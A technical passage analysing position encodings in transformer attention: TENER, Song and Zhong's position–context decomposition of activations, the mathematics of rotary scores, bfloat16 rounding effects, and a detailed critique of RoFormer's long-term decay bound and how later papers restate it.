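Here u and v are learned vectors. The four terms correspond to the four in the original expansion, but the last one is now Toeplitz for every v. It is a weighted sum of cosines and sines of i − j, the same form that a commuting M produces. An ordinary head has to learn this form from among d² possibilities, while TENER's head has it built in. TENER also has no key weights (each head uses a slice of the activations as its keys), and it omits the division by the square root of the head width, which makes the attention weights more concentrated.

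The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of answers that were correct, averaged over at least three runs:

| Dataset | Plain transformer | TENER with division | TENER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (Chinese) | 46.38 | 57.40 | 58.17 |
| Resume (Chinese) | 93.43 | 94.00 | 95.00 |
| OntoNotes 4.0 (Chinese) | 66.49 | 71.72 | 72.43 |
| MSRA (Chinese) | 88.35 | 91.67 | 92.74 |
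| CoNLL2003 (English) | 89.57 | 91.06 | 91.33 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 (English) | 86.73 | 87.94 | 88.43 |

On all four Chinese datasets, TENER did better than a BiLSTM (an older network that reads text word by word in both directions), which did better than the plain transformer. The largest gain was on Weibo, which has only 1,400 training sentences. On every dataset except Resume, most of the improvement remained when Yan and colleagues put the division back. *CRENER* (2024), a later model for Chinese names, also combines signed distances with undivided scores.

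These results support the new score as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from distance, because the change also introduced direction, which may well matter more for names. We also can't tell from F1 scores whether the plain transformer's trained weights had lost the distance pattern. Checking that would require the trained M, from which one can compute PMPᵀ without any text.

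### How content hides the pattern in activations

Many heatmaps directly compare activations (the vectors that one layer passes to the next), without applying M. At the input of a sinusoidal model, the position–position term is then exactly the built-in matrix, but the content terms can hide it. Suppose the width is 512, so each position vector has length 16, and the content vectors have length 64 and random directions. The position vectors then contribute 0.057 to the cosine similarity of neighbours and 0.026 at distance 100. The content terms add random variation of about 0.044 to every entry, so the diagonals are hard to see in a single text.

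Averaging the activations at each position i over many texts makes the position pattern easier to see, because it keeps p_i and shrinks the random content by a factor of the square root of the number of texts. After 100 texts, the content in this example has a length of 6.4. The position part of the cosine similarity then falls from 0.84 between neighbours to 0.38 at distance 100, with random variation of only about 0.02.

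Averaging the similarity matrices of many texts keeps the band that comes from the data, because every text has it. Averaging the vectors at each position first, then comparing the averages, mostly pairs words from different texts. With N texts, the similarity between words of the same text then counts for only 1/N of its original size.

### Song and Zhong's decomposition

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, apply this averaging to every layer of trained models. They write the activation of text c at position t as

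h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The first part, μ, is the average over all texts and positions. The position component pos(t) is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over all positions of text c, minus μ. The remainder is what depends on the particular token at its particular position. The split works for any model, since it uses only averages.

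They computed it from 6,400 text samples, in windows of 512 tokens for the four large models. They left out the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the plots. The table shows their averages over layers for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

| Model | Position scheme | Relative size of pos | Estimated dimensions of pos | Cosine between pos and ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
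| GPT-2 | Learned table | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned table | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM (560 million parameters) | ALiBi | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Rotary | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The relative size of the position components is their largest singular value divided by the largest singular value of all the activations after subtracting μ. This ratio compares only the strongest direction of each, so 0.84 does not mean that position explains 84% of the variance.

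No model in the table uses fixed sinusoids, so these numbers describe position components shaped by training. Song and Zhong compared GPT-2's component with the original sinusoidal encoding and found that the sinusoidal matrix has a sharp spike along its main diagonal, while GPT-2's is smooth, has fewer effective dimensions and contains mostly low frequencies.

The layer-by-layer values are more informative than the averages. In GPT-2 the relative size is 1.00 at the input and still 0.97 after layer 8, then falls to 0.48 after layer 11 and 0.08 after the last layer. A heatmap from the final layer would therefore show almost no effect of position. BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors at the input, so their values there, 0.01 and 0.04, come from sampling noise and from words that favour certain positions. These values are a baseline for the other measurements. On WikiText, a collection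 of Wikipedia articles, Llama 2 starts at 0.03 and stays between 0.06 and 0.08 up to the last layer, so its position component is not far above the baseline.

Dufter and colleagues point out that later layers receive the position vectors only indirectly. One route is the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. Song and Zhong doubt that this explains the smooth position components in later layers, because GPT-2's activations after the first layer are 10.9 times as long as those at the input and nearly perpendicular to them. But the original vectors could still be present. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector to its input and the sum is 10.9 times as long as the input, the sum still contains the input, yet the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.09.

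Song and Zhong also examined what M does to the position component. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the squared size of the component's similarity matrix, and for 99.9% after they insert M. The pattern stays smooth, but this does not mean that it keeps its diagonals, because sin(ωi) sin(ωj) is just as smooth as cos ω(i − j). They also found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term, with μ added to the position component, scores a token higher with itself than with any earlier token at over 80% of positions. This result bears more directly on the diagonals, but the token itself is the last position a causal mask permits, and smooth curves often peak at an end, so some untrained heads would pass this test too.

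The smoothness depends on the training data. A small transformer trained on addition problems had a broken, patchy position matrix, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of it. But BLOOM's component kept its smooth shape when the model received random tokens, so the shape did not depend on which words tend to occur where.

The four-term expansion also works in deeper layers with these components, using pos(t) as the position part and ctx(c) + resid(c, t) as the content. In the heads that Song and Zhong plotted, the position–position term produced attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content–content term produced attention to earlier copies of the same token. Many models rescale each activation just before attention. In those models, the averages must be taken over the rescaled vectors for the four terms to add up to the actual score.

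Subtracting μ centres the position vectors, so anyone comparing pos(t) with the sinusoidal formula should also centre the formula's vectors over the same window.

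## Computing a similarity matrix for rotary encodings

A rotary model has no table of position vectors, so computing a similarity matrix starts with choosing which vectors to compare. Different choices give very different heatmaps, even for the same model.

### Which vectors to compare

The simplest option is to take one vector v and rotate it to every position. Each slice of v (a pair of coordinates that rotates at one frequency) then contributes a cosine of the distance, as in a sinusoidal table, but multiplied by the slice's squared length. The similarity of positions i and j is

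Σ |v_m|² cos(ω_m(i − j)), where v_m is the part of v in slice m

This matrix is exactly Toeplitz and symmetric for every v, but v determines the weight of each frequency. If v is all ones, the slices have equal length and the cosine similarity is the distance curve g(Δ) for the width of the head. If only one slice of v is nonzero, the similarity is a single cosine of Δ, which does not decay with distance. For a random Gaussian v, with head width 64 and base 10,000, the similarity at distance 100 averages 0.56, equal to g(100), but typically differs from it by about 0.1. A plot of the matrix contains information about a trained model only if v comes from one.

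Comparing real queries with real keys gives the attention scores, the only matrix discussed here that the model itself computes. These scores are the right choice for studying what a head attends to, but they depend on both the rotary formula and the content of the text.

Some analysts compare keys with keys. Rotated keys are easy to obtain because a model that generates text can rotate each key once and store it, as *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. But the attention scores don't determine the key–key matrix. Doubling one slice of every key and halving the same slice of every query leaves all the scores unchanged but quadruples that slice's contribution to the key–key matrix. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes a group of such changes, which can scale and rotate each slice of the queries as long as they adjust the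 keys to compensate. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have different key–key heatmaps.

The similarity matrix also depends on whether the software returns keys from before or after the rotation. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on discarding stored keys that the model is unlikely to need, plots both. In most heads, the keys cluster tightly around one direction before rotation and spread along arcs afterwards. A heatmap of the unrotated keys would therefore be bright nearly everywhere, while one of the rotated keys would show bands. Vector lengths can't be used to tell the two versions apart, since rotation preserves them.

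The last option is to compare the activations passed between layers. RoPE affects these only by changing which tokens each position attends to and never rotates them, so a band in an activation heatmap does not directly show the rotary formula. The position component that Song and Zhong extracted from Llama 2's activations was barely above its baseline. Gu and colleagues found that even when they added position vectors at the input of a small rotary model, its deeper layers did not depend on them.

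### The score as a sum of waves

Let R(i) be the matrix that rotates every slice to position i. Rotating back by i and then forward by j is the same as rotating by j − i, so R(i)ᵀR(j) = R(j − i), and the score between a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

(R(i)q) · (R(j)k) = q · R(j − i)k

For a given query and key, the right-hand side contains the positions only as a difference.

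The effect of distance is easier to see one slice at a time. Suppose that before rotation, slice m of the query points at angle α_m and slice m of the key at angle β_m. Rotation adds ω_m i to the first angle and ω_m j to the second. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so with Δ = i − j, which is positive when the key comes before the query,

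score = Σ A_m cos(ω_m Δ + φ_m), where A_m = |q_m| |k_m| and φ_m = α_m − β_m

The formula fixes the frequencies ω_m, while the content and the trained weights set the amplitudes A_m and the phases φ_m. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the same sum with one complex number per slice. Its size is the amplitude, its angle is the phase, and it rotates as the distance grows. They calculate that with a head width of 128, a base of 500,000 and a text of 32,768 tokens, the slice with the highest frequency completes more than 5,215 turns and the slice with the lowest completes about a hundredth of one.

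The effect of such a slow slice on a heatmap depends on its phase. With a phase of zero, its cosine is nearly flat, falling from 1 to 0.997 over the whole text. At −90 degrees, it rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 0.08, which produces a visible slope in favour of distant tokens if the amplitude is large.

Liu and colleagues split each wave into a cosine and a sine:

A_m cos(ω_m Δ + φ_m) = a_m cos(ω_m Δ) + b_m sin(ω_m Δ)

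If slice m of the query is (q_x, q_y) and slice m of the key is (k_x, k_y), then a_m = q_x k_x + q_y k_y and b_m = q_x k_y − q_y k_x. The a_m add up to the dot product of q and k, which is the score at distance zero. Every score in a rotary model is a sum of cosines and sines of the distance with these coefficients, whatever the weights are, although the coefficients vary with the tokens. A sinusoidal model's position–position term has this form only if its weights commute with the shift from one position to the next.

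### Phases and asymmetry

The cosine terms are the same for Δ and −Δ, but the sine terms change sign. For a given query and key, any difference between placing the key before the query and placing it after therefore comes from the sine coefficients b_m, which are zero when the phases are zero. For example, a slice with frequency 0.1, amplitude 1 and phase −0.5 contributes most at Δ = 5, where the angle is zero. It contributes 0.98 when the key is three places before the query and 0.70 when the same key is three places after. If every position has this query and this key, the matrix has constant diagonals, and the brightest is five steps below the main diagonal.

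A phase of +0.5 moves the peak to a key five places ahead of the query. In a model with a causal mask, queries cannot attend to later keys, so the attention weights contain only the falling side of the wave. This can look like a preference for nearby tokens. Computing the scores above the main diagonal before applying the mask shows where the peak is.

Rotating one fixed vector, or comparing keys with keys, can't reveal this kind of asymmetry, because a vector has a phase of zero relative to itself and any matrix of dot products within one set of vectors is symmetric. Rotating two fixed vectors, such as a head's average query and average key, can show displaced peaks without the noise of a particular text. The resulting matrix is still exactly Toeplitz, and it keeps the phases between the two vectors.

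### Relative distance without constant diagonals

A RoPE attention score depends on the query and the key as well as their relative offset, but papers often summarize it less precisely. Zhang and colleagues write that the score "depends solely on the relative offset", and *AdaRoPE* (2026) has nearly the same sentence, although the formulas in both papers correctly include the query and the key. Read literally, the sentence implies that every rotary score matrix is Toeplitz, which an example with three tokens can disprove.

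Suppose a head has a single slice with frequency 1. Token A has the query and key (1, 0), and token B has the query and key (0, 1). The text is A, B, A, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The scores are:

| Query | Key A (0) | Key B (1) | Key A (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.42 |
| B (1) | −0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| A (2) | −0.42 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The diagonal just below the main one contains −0.84 and 0.84. Both scores compare a query with the key one place before it, but one pairs query B with key A and the other pairs query A with key B. The phases are therefore +90 and −90 degrees, so the scores have opposite signs. The Toeplitz fit is 0.50, no better than the average for independent random numbers in a table this small.

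Position affects each score only through the distance between the two tokens, so moving the text to positions 100, 101 and 102 gives the same nine scores. If the text were A, A, A, each diagonal would be constant, with values of 1.00, 0.54 and −0.42 at distances 0, 1 and 2.

The formula gives the same pair of tokens the same score wherever the text starts. The matrix has constant diagonals only if different pairs of tokens also get the same score when they are equally far apart, and whether they do depends on the content. *LLM Biases* (2026) accurately describes the rotary score as entangling relative distance with amplitudes and phases that vary with the content. To isolate a position factor, the paper uses an approximation that drops the phases and gives every key the same amplitudes.

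In some heads, the queries are nearly identical to one another, and so are the keys. The amplitudes and phases are then almost the same for every pair of tokens, so the scores depend almost entirely on distance and the diagonals are nearly constant. *TriAttention* and *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) both examine such heads. The phases are constant but not necessarily zero, and *TriAttention* keeps them because they help determine the distance at which the score peaks. Bias vectors can have a similar effect. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) derives the relative identity for exact rotations and zero biases. The identity still holds when the model adds biases before the rotation, because they become part of the query and the key. Together, the query bias and the key bias add a term to every score. The biases are the same for all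 tokens, so this term is exactly Toeplitz, but it is a learned pattern because training sets the biases.

### The content matrix and the Toeplitz kernel

Gu and colleagues describe the rotary score matrix as a content matrix multiplied entry by entry with a Toeplitz kernel. In real numbers, each frequency needs two such products. Let C_m be the matrix of the coefficients a_m for all queries and keys, D_m the matrix of the b_m, and ∘ the entry-by-entry product. Then

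S = Σ [C_m ∘ cos(ω_m(i − j)) + D_m ∘ sin(ω_m(i − j))]

For the text A, B, A, the matrices are:

| | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The unrotated dot product of A and B is zero, so C contributes nothing to their scores. The values of ±0.84 come entirely from D and the sine kernel. A heatmap of unrotated queries against unrotated keys would not have shown this interaction.

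Gu and colleagues use complex numbers to combine the two products into one, then write a single product for the whole head. That is exact for one frequency, but with several, each frequency needs its own product. They argue that for each distance, some intermediate rotation angle could replace all the separate ones, but their proof relies on the mean value theorem, which does not hold for sums of complex numbers. Two slices with frequencies 1 and 0.01, phases of zero, and coefficients a of +1 and −1 give a counterexample. Their unrotated dot product is zero, so multiplying it by any single kernel gives zero, but the actual score at distance 3 is cos(3) − cos(0.03), or about −1.99.

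ALiBi adds a fixed Toeplitz matrix to the attention scores, so subtracting that matrix recovers the content scores. Rotary encodings have no fixed matrix to subtract, because the size and sign of their pattern depend on the tokens. Averaging the scores along each diagonal doesn't isolate the pattern either, since the average at distance Δ depends on which tokens are Δ apart.

The multiplication also allows distance to change which of two keys scores higher for a query, even when both keys are equally far from it. An additive penalty can't do this because it is the same for both keys. Wu and colleagues give the example of the query "country", for which "France" may score higher than "chair" at one distance and lower at another. Their diagnostic tool takes stored queries and keys and recomputes the scores at other distances. The same procedure is useful for heatmaps because holding a query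 and a key fixed while varying Δ gives the exact distance curve for that pair of tokens.

### Leaving some dimensions unrotated

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *AdaRoPE* describes this as setting some of the frequencies to zero, and if all of them are zero, the model has no position encoding. A slice with frequency zero contributes its ordinary dot product a_m at every distance.

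If one fixed vector supplies all the queries and keys, the unrotated dimensions add the same constant to every entry. The matrix stays Toeplitz, but the constant raises the lowest similarity. Liu and colleagues compare their method with the scheme of the Pythia models, which rotates a quarter of the dimensions. With an all-ones vector, the cosine similarity at each distance under this scheme is 0.75 plus a quarter of the rotated dimensions' cosine similarity, so it can't fall below 0.5. In real text, the unrotated dimensions add a matrix that depends only on content, which normally lowers the Toeplitz fit.

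DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention joins a rotated and an unrotated part in every query and key, each with its own weights. The score is the sum of the two parts' scores, so an analyst can plot them separately and see how much of a band comes from each. (Gu and colleagues give a compact formula for this sum, in which the symbol I has to stand for a matrix of ones. Entry-by-entry multiplication by an identity matrix would erase everything off the main diagonal.)

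### Why rotations

A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street worked out which other transformations could make scores depend on relative position. Suppose that position i acts on a query through a matrix F(i) and on a key through a matrix G(i). The score is then q · F(i)ᵀG(j)k, and positions enter only as a difference if F(i)ᵀG(j) equals some matrix A(i − j). The key weights can absorb a fixed matrix, so one may assume that A(0) is the identity. G(i) is then the inverse of F(i)ᵀ, and it follows that

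A(s + t) = A(s)A(t)

A shift by s followed by a shift by t must equal a single shift by s + t. If A(t) also changes continuously with t, then by a standard theorem A(t) = exp(tL), the matrix exponential, for some fixed matrix L.

In a suitable basis, which the weights can again absorb, A(t) therefore consists only of blocks that shrink or grow exponentially, blocks that rotate (possibly while shrinking or growing), and exceptional blocks that involve powers of t. The researcher mentions RetNet and Mamba-3 as models that combine rotation with shrinking. An exceptional block can produce ALiBi's penalty, which grows in proportion to distance, if the queries and keys are given extra coordinates.

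If encoding position must also leave the lengths of queries and keys unchanged, it can only rotate dimensions or leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues develop the same theory and recover RoPE by choosing pairs of coordinates as the planes of rotation and spacing the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale. The conditions don't determine the frequencies, so they don't guarantee that similarity fades with distance.

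Zhang and colleagues also propose non-commuting rotations in overlapping planes. For a fixed L, however, any such mixture is equivalent to ordinary rotations in some set of perpendicular planes. So for a head that can learn its own query and key weights, the mixture changes the frequencies but doesn't add a new kind of distance curve.

### Rounding errors

The relative property holds in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Jerad and colleagues distinguish the ideal rotation from the one a machine computes, and point out that rounding may not preserve the ideal rotation's structure. Rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%. If v is (1, 0) and the frequency is 1, the exact similarity of any two neighbouring positions is 0.5403. Rounding the rotated coordinates to bfloat16 changes this to 0.5391 for positions 0 and 1, and to 0.5401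 for positions 1 and 2.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested whether numerical precision affects rotary encodings in LLaMA-2-7B. They took 50 texts of 4,096 tokens, added a constant to all the position numbers, and compared the attention weights for different constants. In theory the weights should not change, but in bfloat16 they did, even though the software performed the rotation in 32-bit precision and rounded only the rotated vectors, just before the dot product. The effect disappeared when they used 32-bit precision throughout.

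A model with random weights showed a much smaller discrepancy in bfloat16 than the trained one. This may be because training makes the query and key entries larger. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) estimates that the error in a score grows with the square of the size of those entries.

Most of the change was in the attention paid to the first token, and the rest kept the relative property when that token was excluded. This may partly reflect the measure, because the first token usually receives a large share of the attention and its weights therefore have more room to change. But Wang and colleagues found that the discrepancy in its scores before the softmax also grew as they lengthened the texts from 64 to 8,192 tokens. The first column of a heatmap is therefore the least reliable.

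The errors may also affect training. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on windows of 128,000 tokens that held several documents, with a mask that blocked attention between documents. With this mask, restarting the position numbers in each document should make no difference, but it consistently improved results on RULER, a test of long-text abilities. They suggest that RoPE acts partly as an absolute encoding in bfloat16, and say that this needs further research.

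Rounding affects slow slices differently. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) warns that with a large base, the rotation can become too small to change the stored values. With base 500,000 and a head width of 128, the slowest slice turns by about 2.5 millionths of a radian per token. If its two coordinates are about equal, their bfloat16 values change only once every 1,600 to 3,200 tokens. This only slightly affects a heatmap, because the slice barely changes over such distances anyway.

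*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) reports that aligning where the rotary computation rounds made reinforcement learning more stable, including for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. It also shows that rounding errors average to zero if the exact values are spread evenly between the numbers the format can store. In that case, rounding makes individual heatmap entries noisier but doesn't shift the averages along the diagonals.

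To separate rounding errors from mistakes in the code, one can repeat Wang and colleagues' test on a single head. This involves saving the head's unrotated queries and keys, rotating them in 32-bit precision with positions starting at 0 and then at 1,000, and comparing the two score matrices. The matrices should agree closely, whether or not their diagonals are constant. A large difference suggests an error in the rotation, such as pairing the wrong coordinates for queries but not for keys.

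## The original argument that rotary scores fall with distance

In *RoFormer*, Su and colleagues claim that rotary scores fall with distance when the frequencies are those of the sinusoidal encoding: "the inner-product will decay when the relative position increase". They consider this desirable because distant tokens should have less to do with each other. They support the claim with a short proof and a plot.

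### The strongest version of the claim

Suppose that a query and a key point in the same direction in every slice, so that all the phases are zero. At distance zero, each slice contributes its full amplitude, so the score is at its maximum for those amplitudes and rotation can only lower it. As the distance grows, the fastest slices rotate out of phase within a few tokens and the slower ones follow, so the contributions partly cancel.

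Loveland and colleagues describe the process as phase mismatch. It continues over a wide range of distances because the frequencies are spaced logarithmically. If all the amplitudes are equal, the score follows the distance curve g(Δ).

The decline may not last with other spacings. If the 64 frequencies of a head of width 128 were evenly spaced from 1/64 to 1, the slices would quickly go out of phase, but at distance 402 they would all be almost exactly in phase again. In *Transformer Upgrade Path*, a blog post that contains the same proof, RoFormer's lead author Su (2021) suggests that almost any smooth monotonic choice of frequencies would produce long-range decay. Evenly spaced frequencies fit that description, so the suggestion can hold only over a limited range. Su also tried training the frequencies, found that they hardly moved, and kept the inherited ones.

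This version of the claim applies only to queries and keys that are already aligned. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the dot product of a misaligned pair can increase with distance. The proof in RoFormer covers every query and key, aligned or not, but its conclusion is much weaker.

### The proof

The proof uses one complex number per slice, h_m, whose size is the amplitude A_m and whose angle is the phase φ_m. With n = d/2 slices, the score is

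score = Re Σ h_m e^(iΔω_m), with m running from 0 to n − 1

Here i is the square root of −1, not a position, and Re takes the real part.

Now add up the rotating terms alone, one slice at a time:

S_j = e^(iΔω_0) + e^(iΔω_1) + … + e^(iΔω_(j−1)), with S_0 = 0

These partial sums trace a walk in the plane. Every step has length 1, and step m points at the angle Δω_m. At distance zero, all the steps point the same way, so S_j = j. At distance 100, the early steps, which come from fast slices, point in all directions and keep the walk near its starting point. The late steps come from slices that have barely turned, so the walk straightens out.

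Each rotating term is the difference between two neighbouring partial sums, S_(m+1) − S_m. With three slices, substituting these differences and collecting terms gives

h_0 S_1 + h_1(S_2 − S_1) + h_2(S_3 − S_2) = S_1(h_0 − h_1) + S_2(h_1 − h_2) + S_3 h_2

This rearrangement is called summation by parts, or the Abel transformation. To make the last term look like the others, Su and colleagues define an extra h_n = 0, so that the general form is

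Σ h_m e^(iΔω_m) = Σ S_(m+1)(h_m − h_(m+1))

So far everything is exact. The final step takes absolute values and replaces every difference with the largest one, here called D:

|score| ≤ D × (|S_1| + |S_2| + … + |S_n|), where D is the largest |h_(m+1) − h_m|

The factor D depends only on the query and the key, and the sum depends only on the distance and the frequencies. If the sum falls with distance, so does the upper bound on the size of the score.

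The algebra works for any frequencies, so it can't show that the sum falls with distance. Su and colleagues refer the reader to their plot as evidence that it does.

### What the decay figure plots

The RoFormer figure captioned "Long-term decay of RoPE" plots the average of |S_j| over the n partial sums, not attention scores. Its vertical axis is labeled "relative upper bound". The plotting code in Su's blog post uses width 128, base 10,000 and distances from 0 to 256. It doesn't use any queries, keys or model weights.

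At distance zero, the average is 32.5, the mean of the numbers 1 to 64. The labels on RoFormer's vertical axis run only from 8 to 20, and the curve falls to about 8 near distance 250. It falls because more of the steps in the walk cancel as distance grows.

The average can't fall to zero, however. Neighbouring partial sums differ by a term of length 1, so their lengths add up to at least 1, and the average is at least 0.5. At some enormous distances it returns close to 32.5, because a finite set of frequencies eventually comes nearly back into phase. *Towards Infinite Length Extrapolation* (2026) considers unlimited distances and concludes that rotary scores keep oscillating without decaying. This is compatible with RoFormer's curve, which stops at about 250 tokens.

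### What the bound leaves open

An upper bound on |score| limits how far the score can be from zero. The score can still rise from one distance to the next while the bound falls, as long as it stays within the bound at both distances.

The bound also does not restrict the sign of the score. Replacing a key k with −k reverses the sign of every score but leaves D and the partial sums unchanged. So for every pair whose score falls toward zero, another pair has a score that rises toward zero under the same bound. These changes have very different effects in the softmax. If a score shrinks in magnitude from −10 to −1, its exponential grows by a factor of about 8,100, so the key gains attention relative to keys whose scores have not changed.

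The bound is also loose in the simplest case, where all the h_m equal a positive constant c, as they do when the query and the key are both all ones. At width 128 and distance zero, the score is 64c. The differences between consecutive h_m are all zero except the last, h_n − h_(n−1), which has size c only because h_n is set to 0 by convention. So D = c, and the bound is c × (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,080c, which is 32.5 times the true score.

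All of this excess comes from replacing every difference with the largest. It disappears if the last term stays separate:

|score| ≤ |h_(n−1)| |S_n| + D′ × (|S_1| + … + |S_(n−1)|)

where D′ is the largest difference between two actual slices. For constant h, D′ is zero and the bound at distance zero is exactly 64c. This version remains silent on order and sign.

The bound is easy to check by hand at width 8, using the same four frequencies as in the sinusoidal example. The table compares a constant h, where every h_m is 1, to a tapered h, whose values are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

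| Distance | Constant h: score | Constant h: bound | Tapered h: score | Tapered h: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 9.17 | 2.04 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 4.53 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 9.41 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| 91 | −0.33 | 6.14 | −1.15 | 1.53 |

The bound rises from distance 3 to distance 6, so at this width the bound itself doesn't fall steadily with distance. For the constant h, it never drops below 4 in the table, although four slices of amplitude 1 can't produce a score above 4 at any distance. For the tapered h, it is exact at distance 0 and close at distances 1 and 6.

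### When the bound is better than one without distance

No score can be larger than the sum of its amplitudes, Σ|h_m|. This limit requires no proof about frequencies and is the same at every distance, so the RoFormer bound adds information only where it is smaller. Dividing both bounds by n gives the condition

average of |S_j| < (average of |h_m|) / D

The left side is the curve in RoFormer's figure, and the right side measures how smoothly h varies from slice to slice. The table gives the right side for several shapes of h at width 128. In the tapered examples, all slices have the same phase.

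| Shape of h over the 64 slices | Average of abs(h) | D | Average of abs(S) must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls evenly from c at the fastest slice to c/64 at the slowest | 0.51c | c/64 | 32.5 |
| Constant c, but the 16 slowest slices taper evenly to c/16 | 0.88c | c/16 | 14.1 |
| Constant c | c | c | 1 |
| Alternates between c and −c | c | 2c | 0.5 |
| One slice of size c, the rest zero | c/64 | c | 0.016 |

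No other h does better than the first row. Because h_n is zero and no step can exceed D, the size of h is at most D at the slowest slice, at most 2D at the next, and so on, so its average size is at most 32.5 times D.

In the first row, the RoFormer bound is the smaller of the two throughout the plotted range. Near distance 250, where the curve is at about 8, it limits the score to at most about a quarter of its value at distance zero. In the second row, it is the smaller one only where the plotted curve is below 14.1. For constant h, which the distance curve describes, the bound would have to be at least about eight times smaller to be useful in that range. The real score does decline there, but this proof doesn't show it. In the last two rows, the bound can never be the smaller one, since the average of |S_j| is at least 0.5.

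The bound is therefore useful only if neighbouring slices have similar amplitudes and phases, and the slowest slice has a small amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal but the phases of neighbouring slices are unrelated, the largest difference between neighbours is normally close to twice the amplitude, so such an h falls near the fourth row.

Barbero and colleagues' measurements of Gemma 7B, an open-weight language model from Google, are also far from the favourable shape. They averaged the lengths of the query and key slices over ten Shakespeare quotations. The lengths were much greater on average at the lowest frequencies, and in first-layer heads the large values formed narrow bands. When a large value is next to one near zero, D is about as large as the large value. Gemma's heads have 128 slices. If four isolated slices had nearly all of the amplitude in equal shares, the bound would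 be informative only if the average of |S_j| were below 1/32, which is impossible. The measurements are separate averages for queries and keys, so they only suggest the shape of h for a particular pair, but they make it unlikely that the bound is informative for typical scores in that model.

### How later papers restate the claim

Many later papers repeat the bound correctly but draw a conclusion about attention that doesn't follow from it. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, write that "the upper bound of the attention score" decreases with distance. In the next sentence, they describe this as a property that encourages tokens to attend more to their neighbours. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) also states that RoPE makes a model attend more to closer tokens, and then gives the bound as the reason.

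*CoCA* (2023) explicitly infers from the decay of the sum of the |S_j| that "the attention score decays either". Its method forces each query slice and key slice to point in the same direction, which removes the phases. The h_m become amplitudes, whose differences are no larger than before, and only the real parts of the partial sums matter. The bound is therefore at least as tight, but for constant h at distance zero it is still 32.5 times the score. The stronger argument about aligned pairs applies to this design and doesn't need the bound.

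*GeoPE* (2025), which extends rotary encoding to images and other structured data, argues that the average size of the score decays because the partial sums stay bounded, but a bounded quantity need not fall. It also calls the original RoPE the "arithmetic case", in contrast to its own geometric progression of frequencies, although RoPE's frequencies form a geometric progression too.

Researchers working on models that process both images and text now cite the bound as a cause of failures. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) write in *CoMemo* that "the relative size between tokens decreases as the relative distance increases". "Relative size" is also the label on the vertical axis in Su's plotting code, where it means the average of |S_j|. *CoMemo* concludes that expanding an image from 256 tokens to 1,792 reduces the image's influence on the generated text. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond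 Sequential Distance*, print the bound and then describe cancellation between the slices as "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay".

In the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers*, Li (2026) notes that the contribution of a single frequency oscillates with distance. RoFormer discusses a tendency for scores to fall once many frequencies are added, but Li points out that this doesn't guarantee a lower score at a longer distance for any particular query and key, in any head. *Chimera* (2026) says that RoPE can produce an envelope that decays with distance under simplifying assumptions, but that trained heads can bypass it.

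Chen and colleagues do have evidence that doesn't rest on the bound. As they placed more text between an image and a question, the share of attention on the image fell sharply. They acknowledge that part of this fall is dilution, since the softmax divides its weight among more tokens. When they held the rotary distance between text and image constant, average accuracy in long contexts rose by 4.10%. The distance therefore seems to matter in their trained models, but the effect could come from how the models learned to use it.

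Some papers make a further step from scores to attention weights. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) states that far-apart tokens become increasingly orthogonal and that the softmax turns this into "exponentially smaller attention weights". Even for perfectly aligned pairs, the formula gives a slower decline. If all amplitudes are equal, the score falls roughly in proportion to ln Δ, and the exponential of a logarithm is a power. Write A for the score at distance zero, after the usual division by the square root of the head width, and b for the base. The exponentiated score is then proportional to

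Δ^(−A / ln b)

With base 10,000 and A = 9.2, the exponent is about −1, so a key ten times as far away gets about a tenth of the weight. An exponential curve that fell by the same factor between distances 10 and 100 would fall by a factor of ten billion between 100 and 1,000. The paper reports that measured weights do fall exponentially or faster, and it assumes an exponential limit in its analysis. If the measurements are right, the difference must come from training or the text, because the rotary formula doesn't produce it.

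*Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) likewise says that attention scores "drop rapidly" as distance grows. For aligned pairs with equal amplitudes, this fits the steep start of the distance curve, but not the slow logarithmic decline that follows.

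## Testing which queries and keys give falling scores

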